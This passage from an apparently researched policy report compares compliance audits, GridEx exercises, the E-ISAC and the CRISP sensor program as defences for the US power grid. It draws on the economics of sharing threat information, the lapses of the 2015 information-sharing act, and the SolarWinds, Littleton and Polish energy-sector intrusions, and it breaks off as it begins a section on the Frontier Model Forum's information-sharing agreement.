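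A better demonstration would be a case in which a CRISP alert led a utility to an intruder its own staff had missed. Neither Ball's testimony nor the inspector general's evaluations describe one. Secrecy is part of the reason, since a utility gains little from announcing a break-in, and the details might show the attacker how analysts detected it. But the E-ISAC could publish the number of such cases without naming anyone.

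In 2019 and 2020, CRISP shared more than 1,100 threat indicators with private companies, or about 46 a month, according to an evaluation that the DOE Office of Inspector General summarized in 2023. Over the same two years, the department sent more than 7 million data items to the Department of Homeland Security. The much smaller number may be a good sign, because a security team can look into 46 indicators a month. But without knowing how many matched anything at a utility, nobody can tell whether these were the right indicators to share.

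The evaluations also raise doubts about how much classified information reaches companies. The department issued no security clearances to private-sector representatives for this purpose in 2019 or 2020. It had 32 active in 2021 and 67 in 2022, but officials said they had shared no classified threat information with those representatives. Ball, by contrast, told Congress in 2025 that CRISP participants receive both classified and unclassified information. Practice may have changed since then, or another agency may provide the briefings. Classified intelligence can also help a utility whose staff have no clearances, if the government can turn a match into an unclassified alert.

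The 2023 evaluation found that the department had done what the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required. The evaluators interviewed staff and reviewed policies and procedures, but said they "did not test the effectiveness" of the department's efforts. The evaluation therefore has much the same limits as a CIP audit.

APPA, LPPC and TAPS want measures of results from NERC, and these would not be hard to devise for CRISP. The E-ISAC could report each year how many site alerts it sent, how many pointed to a real intrusion, and how many of those intrusions the utility already knew about. It could also report the median number of days between the first suspicious connection and the alert.

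The Department of Energy could also test the program. With the consent of a few utilities, a laboratory team could make some of their computers behave as if they were infected, without telling the CRISP analysts. Some of these computers would contact servers on the government's lists, and others would contact new servers on no list. The team would measure what share of each group the analysts noticed and how long they took. The measured shares would replace the invented 5% in the example above.

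## Law and incentives for sharing threat information

CRISP collects data from utilities automatically, but much of what the E-ISAC learns depends on companies choosing to report it. Reporting takes staff time and may lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. A company may therefore report nothing, even if it would gain a great deal from everyone reporting.

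### Ten companies with one incident each

Suppose ten companies each have one incident a year. A company that reports its incident loses 5, counting staff time, legal advice and the risk of embarrassment, and each of the other nine companies gains 1. Each report therefore leaves the group better off by 4 overall (9 minus 5), but the company that sent it is worse off by 5.

If all ten report, each receives 9, loses 5 and ends up 4 ahead. If one keeps quiet while the others report, which economists call free riding, it still receives 9 and loses nothing, while each of the others receives 8, loses 5 and ends up 3 ahead. Whatever the others do, a company is 5 better off staying silent. If all ten reason this way, nobody reports and everyone gets 0 instead of 4.

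Companies that deal with each other for years may be able to sustain reporting by threatening to all stop for good once anyone is caught keeping quiet. Silence then earns a company 9 once and nothing afterwards, while reporting earns it 4 every year. Reporting is the better choice as long as the company values next year's gain at more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the same gain this year, as nearly any utility would. But it is hard to catch a company that hides an incident. The threat is more credible among a dozen security managers who know each other than in a center with 1,900 members and partners.

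### Two economic models

Companies may refuse to share even if reporting itself is free, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, each of two firms decides how much to spend on security (*x*) and benefits from a fraction of the other's spending (θ, between 0 and 1), depending on how much the other shares. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimize its total expected cost:

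P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here P₁ is the probability of a breach at firm 1 and L₁ is the firm's loss if one occurs. The model assumes that spending by either firm lowers this probability, with diminishing returns, and that shared information never makes a firm's own spending more useful. It also assumes that neither firm gains customers when the other is breached.

Both firms are better off if an outside body sets and enforces the fraction of its information that each must share. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If two firms that would each spend $10 alone share half of what they know, each spends about $6.70 and receives information worth about $3.30, so each is as secure as before while spending a third less.

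Under other assumptions, sharing changes the chance of a breach. For one formula in the paper, with a loss of 100 and shared information equivalent to one unit of the other firm's spending, that chance falls from 10% to about 7%. For another, it rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm still saves money overall. But the model includes only the firm's own losses, and in a power outage much of the harm falls on customers.

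Sharing collapses once the firms can choose how much to share. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 needs less security spending of its own and cuts it. Firm 2 then has less to pass on, so firm 1's costs rise. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share anything. (Strictly, a firm that receives nothing in return loses nothing by sharing in this model, so ruling out one-sided sharing takes some small cost of reporting as well.)

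This mechanism is probably weaker among large utilities, because the CIP standards limit how far they can cut their defenses. A utility loses nothing by sharing information with a neighbor that cannot reduce its spending. Audits may therefore make sharing a little easier, although they also give lawyers a reason to fear it. Small distribution companies outside the standards can still cut their defenses.

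The paper proposes that the sharing body charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm then has as much reason to prevent the other's losses as its own, and the charges and subsidies are expected to cancel out. But the sharing body would have to know every firm's potential losses and how its spending affects its risk. A utility seems unlikely to agree to pay for a break-in at another utility based on estimates of these.

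*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which firms compete. The firms choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, which affects both their costs and customer demand, and then set prices. In the model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other instead of acting as substitutes. Sharing is also worth more where customers can easily switch between firms, and large firms gain more from it than small ones.

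Most local power companies have no competitors for the customers connected to their wires, so the competitive benefit in this model hardly applies to them. The result on size fits the prominence of large utilities in CRISP, but the price of joining explains that just as well. Both papers are theoretical, and Gordon and colleagues had little evidence to cite, only a 2002 survey. About 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Most ISACs were only a few years old at the time.

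### Changing the incentive to report

The table uses the same ten companies to show how different measures would change the result of one report. It excludes the cost of analysts, inspectors and sensors.

| Change | Effect on the reporting company | Effect on the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | +4 |
| Cost of reporting falls to 2 | −2 | +7 |
| Cost falls to 2 and the reporter gets help worth 3 | +1 | +10 |
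| Fine of 24 for silence, with a one-in-four chance of discovery | +1 compared with silence | +4 |
| A sensor sends the report at no extra cost | 0 | +9 |

Anonymity and legal protection reduce what a company loses by reporting, but it still loses if it gets nothing back. The E-ISAC's analysts can make reporting worthwhile by telling the company whether others have seen the same intruder and what to do next. Anonymity can also make a report less useful. If leaving out which model of gateway was hacked halves the report's value to each recipient, the total value falls from 9 to 4.5, which is still more than the company's reduced loss of 2.

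A regulator can instead require companies to report incidents, if it has some way of finding the ones they don't report. If it finds one in four of those, the fine has to exceed 20 before a company would rather report at a cost of 5. Companies that report only because they have to may also disclose very little. If a report is worth less than about 0.56 to each of the nine recipients, the group would be better off without it. Companies may also find ways around a loosely worded rule, as the few reports filed under CIP-008 suggest.

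The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers a wider group of industries and requires certain companies to report incidents and ransom payments to the government. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the White House has been reviewing the text since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The reports will go only from industry to government, and only after an incident, so they could not replace a warning from one utility to another while the attacker is still active.

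With a sensor such as CRISP's, a company decides only once whether to share data, before it knows whether it will have anything to hide, so its lawyers don't weigh whether to disclose each embarrassing incident. The company also gets alerts about its own network, which gives it a self-interested reason to join. Some companies can still free ride, because the E-ISAC passes indicators from CRISP to members that don't pay for a sensor. This helps defend the grid but makes it harder to persuade other companies to pay the fee.

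### What the 2015 sharing act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) to reduce the legal risk of voluntary reports. For example, the utility described earlier, whose remote-access gateway was breached over a weekend, might want to send the E-ISAC and a neighboring company the address of the intruder's server and the signature of the program left behind.

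A utility's first legal concern is being sued for sharing threat information. *Protection from liability* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving threat indicators and defensive measures in accordance with the act. The same section protects companies that monitor networks as the act allows, which matters for sensors that record traffic. A customer could still sue over the breach itself, because the section covers only the monitoring and the sharing.

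According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the main conditions are that the company shares for a cybersecurity purpose, removes personal data and protects the information with security controls. The utility would check the file and delete personal details unrelated to the threat, such as the name of the engineer whose password the intruder used, but it could keep the server's address. To get liability protection for a report to the federal government, the utility normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's sharing process. An email to an FBI agent would not usually qualify, though some of the act's other protections could still apply.

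The act also exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat information or help each other against an attack. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, so a journalist could not obtain it through a public-records request. A company that sends a document to the government does not give up any right to keep it out of court as privileged, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

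The protection against regulators is less complete. Governments generally may not use shared indicators to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activity, but they may use them when writing new cybersecurity rules. This restriction may not protect a utility that left out a login check the CIP standards require, because the omission might not count as lawful activity. The restriction also applies to governments, and NERC is a private corporation, so the utility would rely mainly on the E-ISAC's separation from NERC's enforcement staff.

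The act does little to solve the free-rider problem. It does not let federal agencies demand information from a company, or make the company's access to government indicators, federal grants or federal contracts depend on what it shares. An agency therefore cannot use the act to limit reports to companies that submit them, which would be an obvious answer to free riding. This protects small companies with little to offer, but the act can encourage sharing only by making it easier.

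### Lapses, extensions and the December deadline

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of its original ten years. Its protections lapsed until November 12, when Congress extended them to January 30, 2026. They lapsed again from January 31 to February 3. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the law ending the second lapse extended the act to September 30, 2026, and renewed it retroactively from its original expiry. Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected retroactively, but their lawyers could not have promised this at the time.

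The next extension came in a temporary spending bill and runs only to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. At the end of November, Congress was discussing another temporary bill to keep the government open into February or March, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. That bill could extend the act again.

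A longer renewal has support in both parties and from the administration. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a 10-year extension into the annual defense bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Electric utilities also support renewal (Geller 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

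The main obstacle to renewing the act is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. He wants any long renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that talks between Paul and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, had made no progress.

The public evidence on how the lapses affected sharing consists of personal accounts rather than figures. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change." He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is plausible, because companies already in a sharing program have paid for the software and legal agreements, while a newcomer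 must decide whether to pay for them under a law that may expire in ten weeks.

NERC said during the first lapse that the E-ISAC's work was continuing as before. That statement does not show that members reported as much as they had in September. The center's confidentiality rules still applied, but they cannot make a court dismiss a lawsuit.

CISA also planned to keep its automated exchange of indicators online, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). A former CISA official told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that data shared before the lapse would stay protected and that no immediate disruption was expected. New incidents were harder, because companies would have to discuss them with their lawyers before sharing.

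The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies' exchanges of threat information, and even the market for some security services, might collapse without the act. Nothing like that seems to have happened during the two lapses, but they lasted only about six and a half weeks in total. Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown and Daniel says that CISA has been issuing fewer alerts because it has less funding and fewer staff. A useful study would track the same companies' voluntary reports before, during and after each lapse, and compare them with the reports those companies had to file.

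A simple renewal would also keep the act's 2015 definitions, which don't specifically mention artificial intelligence. Daniel thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for Congress, reported on November 20 that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to voluntarily share information about AI tools.

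### Closed meetings between industry and government

Planning a joint response is harder than sharing an address, because it may require several companies and agencies to discuss their weaknesses together. From 2006 they could do this under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework set up by the Department of Homeland Security. Without such a framework, a group that gives a federal agency collective advice may fall under a 1972 law on advisory committees. That law generally requires the agency to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and make the group's papers available. These requirements would make it impractical to hold a meeting about which substations would be hardest to replace.

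The Department of Homeland Security exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, then ended the council in March 2025. Utilities could still report intruders to the government, because the act does not cover a company that only passes on facts. But without the council, lawyers had to consider whether a joint planning session counted as collective advice, and a cautious lawyer would tell a client to say less or not attend.

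ANCHOR-CI replaced the council in 2026, giving industry and government a forum again. But only Congress, not the department, can grant companies immunity from lawsuits or an exemption from antitrust law. Participants still depend largely on the 2015 sharing act for those protections, and it expires in December.

Even while the act is in force, it covers only threat indicators and defensive measures. It probably applies when a utility describes the server an intruder used, but probably not when its chief executive admits that the company has no spare for its most important transformer. A separate law from 2002 can keep sensitive information about infrastructure from public disclosure and limit its use in lawsuits, but only if the company submits it voluntarily and asks for protection in the required form, which people rarely do during a conversation.

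## Whether exercises and sharing defend better than audits

Laws that make sharing safer improve defense only if the shared warnings expose or stop attacks that would otherwise succeed. Three cases allow a rough test of whether warnings and exercises do this better than audited controls: the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, a 2023 intrusion at a town utility in Massachusetts, and a December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites.

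These incidents are a biased test because the attackers got in each time. Attacks that a patched firewall stops rarely lead to published reports, so known incidents make preventive controls look weaker than they are.

### SolarWinds

Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies use to monitor their networks. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* dates the start of the campaign to March 2020 or earlier. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered a new phone to receive an employee's login codes.

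An audit would have had little chance of catching the SolarWinds compromise. A CIP rule that took effect in October 2020 requires utilities to check, where they can, that software for high- and medium-impact systems comes from the real supplier and that nobody has altered it on the way. The malicious Orion updates would have passed because SolarWinds had built and signed them itself, and a utility that installed them promptly that spring was less safe than one that neglected them.

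An older CIP rule was more useful. It requires utilities to block any traffic crossing the boundary around critical systems, entering or leaving, unless they have listed it as necessary. The back door had to contact a server on the internet for instructions, so it would have stayed idle behind such a boundary. But the rule does not cover ordinary office networks, where most of the exposed utilities seem to have run Orion. A quarter of utilities were exposed, but Utility Dive reported that far fewer had found the software in their control systems.

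Sharing worked quickly once the SolarWinds hack became public. The E-ISAC alerted utilities, and the industry's chief executives held a call as the story broke (E&E News, *Major hack hits energy companies, U.S. agencies*). NERC then gave utilities until January 5 to report whether they had the software on their office or control networks and to hand over any forensic data (CyberScoop, *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor, asks how exposed*). FERC staff and the E-ISAC later published joint advice on protecting against compromised suppliers (Industrial Cyber, *NERC, FERC highlight need for continued vigilance around supply chain compromises*).

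The alerts came about nine months after the campaign began. CRISP's sensors may well have recorded some of the back door's connections during that time, but there is no public account of the program detecting them. Manny Cancel of the E-ISAC said in April 2021 that the "overwhelming majority" of utilities had seen no sign of the hackers controlling their machines. David Doggett of Red Balloon Security told Utility Dive that it was too early to be confident, since the hackers could have left other back doors in network equipment and control devices.

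### Littleton

The FBI called Nick Lawler, the head of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, on November 17, 2023, the day after GridEx VII ended. The caller said Littleton was one of about 200 organizations that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had hacked, and asked Lawler to click on a link sent to his personal email. Lawler thought it was a scam. He called the local FBI office but still had doubts until federal agents arrived the following Monday morning, according to the American Public Power Association.

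Other accounts give the FBI less credit. Dragos (2025), a case study by the company that supplied the utility's network sensors, does not mention the call. Lyons, who interviewed Lawler for The Register, writes that Dragos had installed the sensors in August and that they picked up unexpected traffic with China. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) credits the utility with noticing the breach.

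The order of events shows whether local monitoring or government intelligence found the intruder. In Lawler's account to the association, which is the most specific, the call came first. The sensors, which had been running for a month or two, then showed where the intruder had been. Dragos also has a commercial reason to emphasize its own role.

A firewall update might have kept the intruder out. Fortinet, the manufacturer, released one in December 2022, and the intruder got in during February 2023. The company that managed Littleton's network had still not installed the update that August, Lyons reports.

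The CIP patching rule would not necessarily have prevented this, even if it had applied. It allows 35 days to notice a fix and another 35 to install it, or 70 days in total. The deadline would have been February 9 for a fix released on December 1, and March 11 for one released on December 31. A fully compliant utility could have been open to attack for part or all of February, and could have installed the fix after the intruder was already inside.

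In any case, the rule did not apply. Littleton distributes power to a small town and owns no power plants, so it is outside the bulk electric system that the CIP standards protect. No auditor would have looked at the firewall, or at the "flat" network behind it, on which anyone with an administrator's password could reach every system. (MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a magazine article, credits a divided network with keeping the intruder out of the control systems. This is hard to reconcile with Lawler's description, or with the case study by Dragos, which lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems.)

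Littleton did get its sensors through a voluntary program, which belonged to the American Public Power Association and was paid for by the federal government. By early 2025 the program had awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities, or about $440,000 each. That is a lot of money for a small utility, but the country has roughly 2,000 community-owned utilities.

A rehearsal might have saved a few days. Lawler now advises other managers to get to know their regional FBI office before an incident, because he would have reacted faster if he had known whom to trust. But the main delay came later, because federal officials wanted to watch the intruder's methods, which left the utility's networks exposed for about another month.

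### Poland

On December 29, 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, describes both attacks in detail. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

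The farms kept generating, but their grid operators could no longer monitor or control them. A Polish minister said the attacks had come very close to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The response team calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms it examined had stopped at once.

The attackers used simple methods to get into the farms. Each farm had a firewall that let staff log in remotely with only a password, and many of the controllers behind it still had their factory default passwords. The attackers logged in, loaded corrupted software onto one make of controller and deleted the files on another. They then reset the firewalls, which destroyed most of the evidence.

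The CIP standards address most of these failures, but mainly for high- and medium-impact systems. An American wind farm of similar size would normally be low-impact, if the standards covered it at all. The right-hand column below reflects the new version of the low-impact rules that FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved in March 2026.

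| Failure at the Polish farms | Rule for high- and medium-impact systems | New rule for low-impact systems |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login with only a password | Second proof of identity required | Remote users must authenticate, and a password may be enough |
| Factory passwords on controllers | Utility must change them | Not among the controls added |
| Logs lost when attackers reset the firewall | Logs kept for 90 days at the most important sites | No fixed period |
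| Nobody noticed the attackers exploring the network | Detection at the boundary of the most important sites | Detection of malicious traffic in and out |

An auditor could find a factory password in an afternoon, and changing it takes almost no work. The change also worked in Poland, where some farms had set a different administrator password on the computer that displays the substation's controls. The attackers tried to break those passwords, failed, and left the computers undamaged. Records of a basic security measure stopping a state attacker are rare, and this one exists only because the same attackers succeeded elsewhere.

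Audits would not necessarily have protected the farms, because a company can fail an audit, or pass one and then install a new controller carelessly. The new American rules also leave out the change that seems to have mattered most. The rules could still have helped to detect the attack, since the attackers were altering settings at one farm by December 8 and scanning others on December 25.

The large heat plant's own software stopped the attack while it was wiping more than 100 computers. The program watches decoy files and raises an alarm if anything starts to alter them. Ordinary antivirus software had missed the malware. The CIP standards require protection against malicious code but let each utility choose the method, so a plant with only antivirus software could have passed an audit and still lost those computers.

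Sharing the malware's file signature would have achieved little. The program belonged to no known family, and its internal dates suggest the attackers built it three days before using it. When the plant's software blocked it, they produced a modified version with a different signature the same day.

A border sensor might have done better, because the attackers reached the plant partly through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from but whose exit addresses are public. A program like CRISP could have flagged repeated connections from those addresses to a power company's login page. But someone would still have had to act on the alert. Months earlier, the plant's software had detected a likely theft of passwords, and an intruder went on to copy the plant's entire database of accounts. CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same attacker.

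### The report that nobody had to file

A second, smaller heat plant came under attack the same morning. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7:00. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the staff at first assumed one of them had made a mistake. The plant reported the shutdown to the national response team for information only.

The team had just seen the other attacks and suspected a connection. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attackers' path from a wind farm's firewall to its cellular router, and from there onto a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A setting on that network let any device contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password.

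No border sensor would have detected this attack, because the attackers never came through the plant's firewall. They tried to log in to the firewall from inside but failed. An audit might have found the factory password, but perhaps not the attackers' route, which the team believes no attacker had used before.

This is the best evidence for sharing in any of the three cases. The plant had no confirmed incident, so it would have had nothing to report under a rule that covered only confirmed incidents. The Record contrasts the report with the narrower duties in the European Union's main cybersecurity law. The American rules are also narrow. CIP-008 applies to events that a utility has classified as intrusions or attempts, so an event classified as a "contractor error" would never be reported to the E-ISAC under it. This helps explain why CIP-008 produces so few reports.

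The staff at the smaller plant also did what players rehearse in GridEx. They reset the controllers, reloaded saved settings and had the plant running again before any customer lost heat. They started at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and the resets erased the controllers' logs. Players in an exercise can practice copying the evidence first. But no public record shows whether the staff had ever rehearsed, so their success is not evidence that exercises work.

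### The four mechanisms compared

| | Compliance audits | GridEx | E-ISAC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | About 1,673 US entities, but few local distribution systems | More than 370 organizations in 2025 | More than 1,900 members and partners, with over 85% of North American meters | Companies serving over 90% of US customers, mostly large ones |
| Compulsory? | Yes, with fines | No | No, apart from CIP-008 reports | No, and most participants pay |
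| Part of defensive effect | Prevention, with some detection and recovery | Recovery | Prevention and detection | Detection |
| How fast it adapts | Years for a new standard | A new scenario every two years | Hours to days | Days, once analysts know what to look for |
| Who judges the result | Regional auditors, from the utility's own records | The players and the organizers | The E-ISAC and its members | Program managers, with federal inspectors checking legal duties |
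| Evidence of defensive effect | Incidents show that the controls matter, but no published study compares intrusions with and without audits | A survey that a third of organizations answered, and some changed plans | Members' testimonials without figures | Reports on Volt Typhoon seven months before the public warning, but no published case of an intruder removed |

The groups in the first row are less distinct than they look there. A large utility can appear in all four columns, and Littleton may not have appeared in any of them before 2023.

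Audits adapt much more slowly than exercises and information sharing. A NERC review recommended the new low-impact controls in October 2022, NERC filed the standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026. The whole Littleton intrusion took place during that time. Virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several separate systems, was already common in other industries when NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve standards that allow for it. Those standards take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). But a slow rule can be good enough for an old weakness such as factory passwords, which were a familiar problem long before the CIP standards existed.

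The evidence in the last row is weak for all four mechanisms. Ball told Congress in December 2025 that no cyberattack had ever cut off power to customers in North America. Any of the four mechanisms could explain that, but it may also be that no capable state has yet tried.

### Positions on audits and voluntary programs

The industry usually holds that standards set a minimum and that information sharing deals with new threats. Ball calls the CIP standards a "common, universal foundation" and argues that threats change too fast for standards to be enough without sharing. Aaronson (2026), who spoke to the same House subcommittee on behalf of the investor-owned utilities, describes three layers of defense and puts compliance with mandatory standards first, ahead of partnerships with government. Neither claims that voluntary programs can replace audits, although both lead or represent organizations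 that would prefer flexible programs to more rules.

The SolarWinds attack fits the view that exercises and sharing defend better than audits, because no regulator could have written a rule in time. The attack on wind farms in Poland fits it badly, because the farms lacked minimum security measures. Sharing information would not have helped a site where anyone could look up the controller's password in a manual.

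Others worry that small utilities are being left out. Adrienne Lotto, the head of grid security at the American Public Power Association, asked Congress in January 2026 to renew a program of federal help for them. ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2026) quotes her calling the program a "once in a generation opportunity" for utilities that lack resources. Tammer Haddad, who commented on FERC's low-impact rule as an individual, wanted both a federal task force for small utilities and regional centers to monitor their networks. FERC replied that a task force was outside the scope of the rule.

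Neither of them opposes voluntary programs, but their requests imply that such programs, on their own, mostly attract companies that already have security staff. CRISP's history supports this, since it began with large utilities and needed federal money to bring in small ones. Ball effectively conceded the point when he asked Congress to keep paying for small utilities to join.

The same objection applies to audits, however, because CIP auditors do not visit Littleton either. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that FERC could not be sure its threshold for mandatory compliance dealt adequately with an attack spread across many places. The attack in Poland was of this kind and targeted dozens of sites that were each too small to matter much. All the commenters on FERC's low-impact rule, including NERC and the utilities' associations, agreed that coordinated attacks on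 such sites were a risk to the whole system.

Extending audits to more companies would cost money. FERC estimates that the new low-impact rule will cost each of 406 small entities about $34,000, including about $15,000 for paperwork over three years. Across all 1,673 entities, the paperwork comes to about $8.3 million a year, not far below CRISP's budget. In GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), some industry participants also complained that overlapping rules create redundant work. Still, $34,000 is much less than a place in CRISP has cost, and a company that still uses factory passwords would probably get more protection from complying with the rule than from joining CRISP.

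A third position is that audits and voluntary programs depend on each other. CERT Polska's recommendations to energy companies fit this position because they combine measures an auditor could check, such as changing passwords and reviewing the settings of private mobile networks, with an appeal to report unexplained failures. The three cases support this position better than the other two. Basic controls would have stopped much of the damage in Poland and might have protected Littleton. But utilities also needed outsiders to tell them about intrusions: a security company that had itself been hacked in the SolarWinds case, the FBI at Littleton, and the national response team at the second Polish heat plant.

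### How sharing and exercises depend on rules

The logs that a utility searches after a warning often exist because the CIP standards require them. The standards set a minimum of 90 days for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems at control centers. When the SolarWinds warnings arrived in mid-December 2020, a utility that kept exactly 90 days of logs could have searched back to about mid-September. It would have had no record of the six months before that, when most victims installed the malicious updates. At Littleton, 90 days of logs would have covered less than a third of the time the intruder was inside.

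The attackers reset the firewalls at the Polish wind farms, which left few logs to search. Investigators could follow the attack on the second heat plant only because one router ran old software that happened to keep its event records through a reset. A rule requiring companies to store copies of their logs on a separate machine would have preserved far more evidence.

A 90-day rule also depends on information sharing, because it helps only if somebody knows what to search for. For the SolarWinds back door, that knowledge came from FireEye.

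Exercises are similarly tied to the rules, because CIP-008 requires utilities to test their response plans for high- and medium-impact systems every 15 months. *CIP-008-6 R2 Incident Response* (Georgoulis, 2025), a presentation by a security analyst at the regional body Texas RE, lists three ways to do this: responding to an actual reportable incident, holding a paper drill or tabletop discussion of one, or running an operational exercise. An incident is reportable if an attacker has compromised or disrupted a critical system or its protections.

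In practice, utilities have had to rely on drills to test their plans. None of the reports they filed from 2021 to 2024 described a successful intrusion, so hardly any company can have used a real incident instead. Georgoulis also points utilities to GridEx as a resource, so the regional bodies that audit the plans are helping to bring participants to the exercise.

GridEx alone cannot meet the duty, because it takes place every 24 months and the plan must be tested at least every 15. A utility that tested its plan during GridEx VIII in November 2025 must test it again by the end of February 2027, and GridEx IX will probably be in November 2027. One extra test between August 2026 and February 2027 would keep both gaps within the limit. A company that spent both days of GridEx on gunfire and drones, with no intrusion into its critical computers, would have had useful practice but would not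 have tested this plan. For low-impact systems the interval is 36 months, so taking part in every GridEx could satisfy that rule.

The 15-month rule probably keeps some companies from skipping the practice in years without a GridEx, and GridEx and its ready-made kits probably keep many from repeating the same easy discussion every time.

### What a fair measurement would need

Real attacks are too rare for counting them to show which mechanism works best. Suppose 1% of utilities suffer a serious intrusion each year and a program cuts this to 0.5%. A study with the usual 5% chance of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need to follow about 4,700 utilities in the program and 4,700 outside it for a year, but the United States has only about 3,000 in total.

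A study using simulated attacks would need far fewer utilities. If testers could break into half of ordinary utilities unnoticed but only 30% of those in a program, about 93 utilities in each group would be enough. CISA already offers utilities free penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and Littleton had one after its intrusion. If testers used the same methods everywhere and recorded whether each utility noticed, how long it took and how soon it recovered, the results would cover all three parts of defensive effect.

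The groups would also have to be comparable. Utilities that join CRISP are larger and richer than those that don't, so they would probably do better in a test even if the sensors were useless. A lottery would solve this problem: if Congress funds more help for small utilities and more apply than the money covers, the Department of Energy could choose recipients at random and send testers to both groups a year later.

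Regulators cannot assign audits by lottery so easily, but researchers could instead compare plants on either side of a CIP threshold. A power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more can count as medium-impact, while a slightly smaller one is usually low-impact. Plants just above and just below that size should be similar apart from the rules they follow. Some owners have divided their control systems to stay under the threshold, so researchers would have to account for that.

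Someone other than the program's managers should judge the results and publish them without naming companies. Michael Ravnitzky, another individual who commented on FERC's low-impact rule, made a similar proposal. He wanted NERC to study how attackers could move from low-impact sites to the wider grid, with companies anonymously reporting measurable indicators of detection and response. FERC declined to order a study because NERC already had related work under way, but it did not say whether that work would measure results.

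Federal officials have resisted similar requests. In 2023 GAO recommended that the White House's cyber office choose outcome measures for the government's threat-sharing initiatives. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation.

The latest request comes from the industry itself. In July 2026, the American Public Power Association and two other public power groups asked NERC to tie spending to measurable performance. They also want the results to influence later budgets, including decisions on whether to expand a program or rely on something that already works well. They say the aim is to pay for demonstrable value and "not simply expanded activity."

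The same three groups had opposed the study that Ravnitzky wanted, arguing that it would duplicate NERC's existing work. That position is compatible with their request about what NERC should report, since they are trying to avoid waste in both cases. But NERC cannot measure detection or recovery without data from utilities, and the groups' members would have to supply much of it. The groups did not offer that data in their request.

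## Threat-sharing bodies for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of NERC, which can charge a whole industry for a threat-sharing center and require companies to answer its alerts. Six developers share some information under a voluntary agreement. The US government has published a guide to sharing information and planned a national center, but it does not seem to have opened it.

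### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most capable models.

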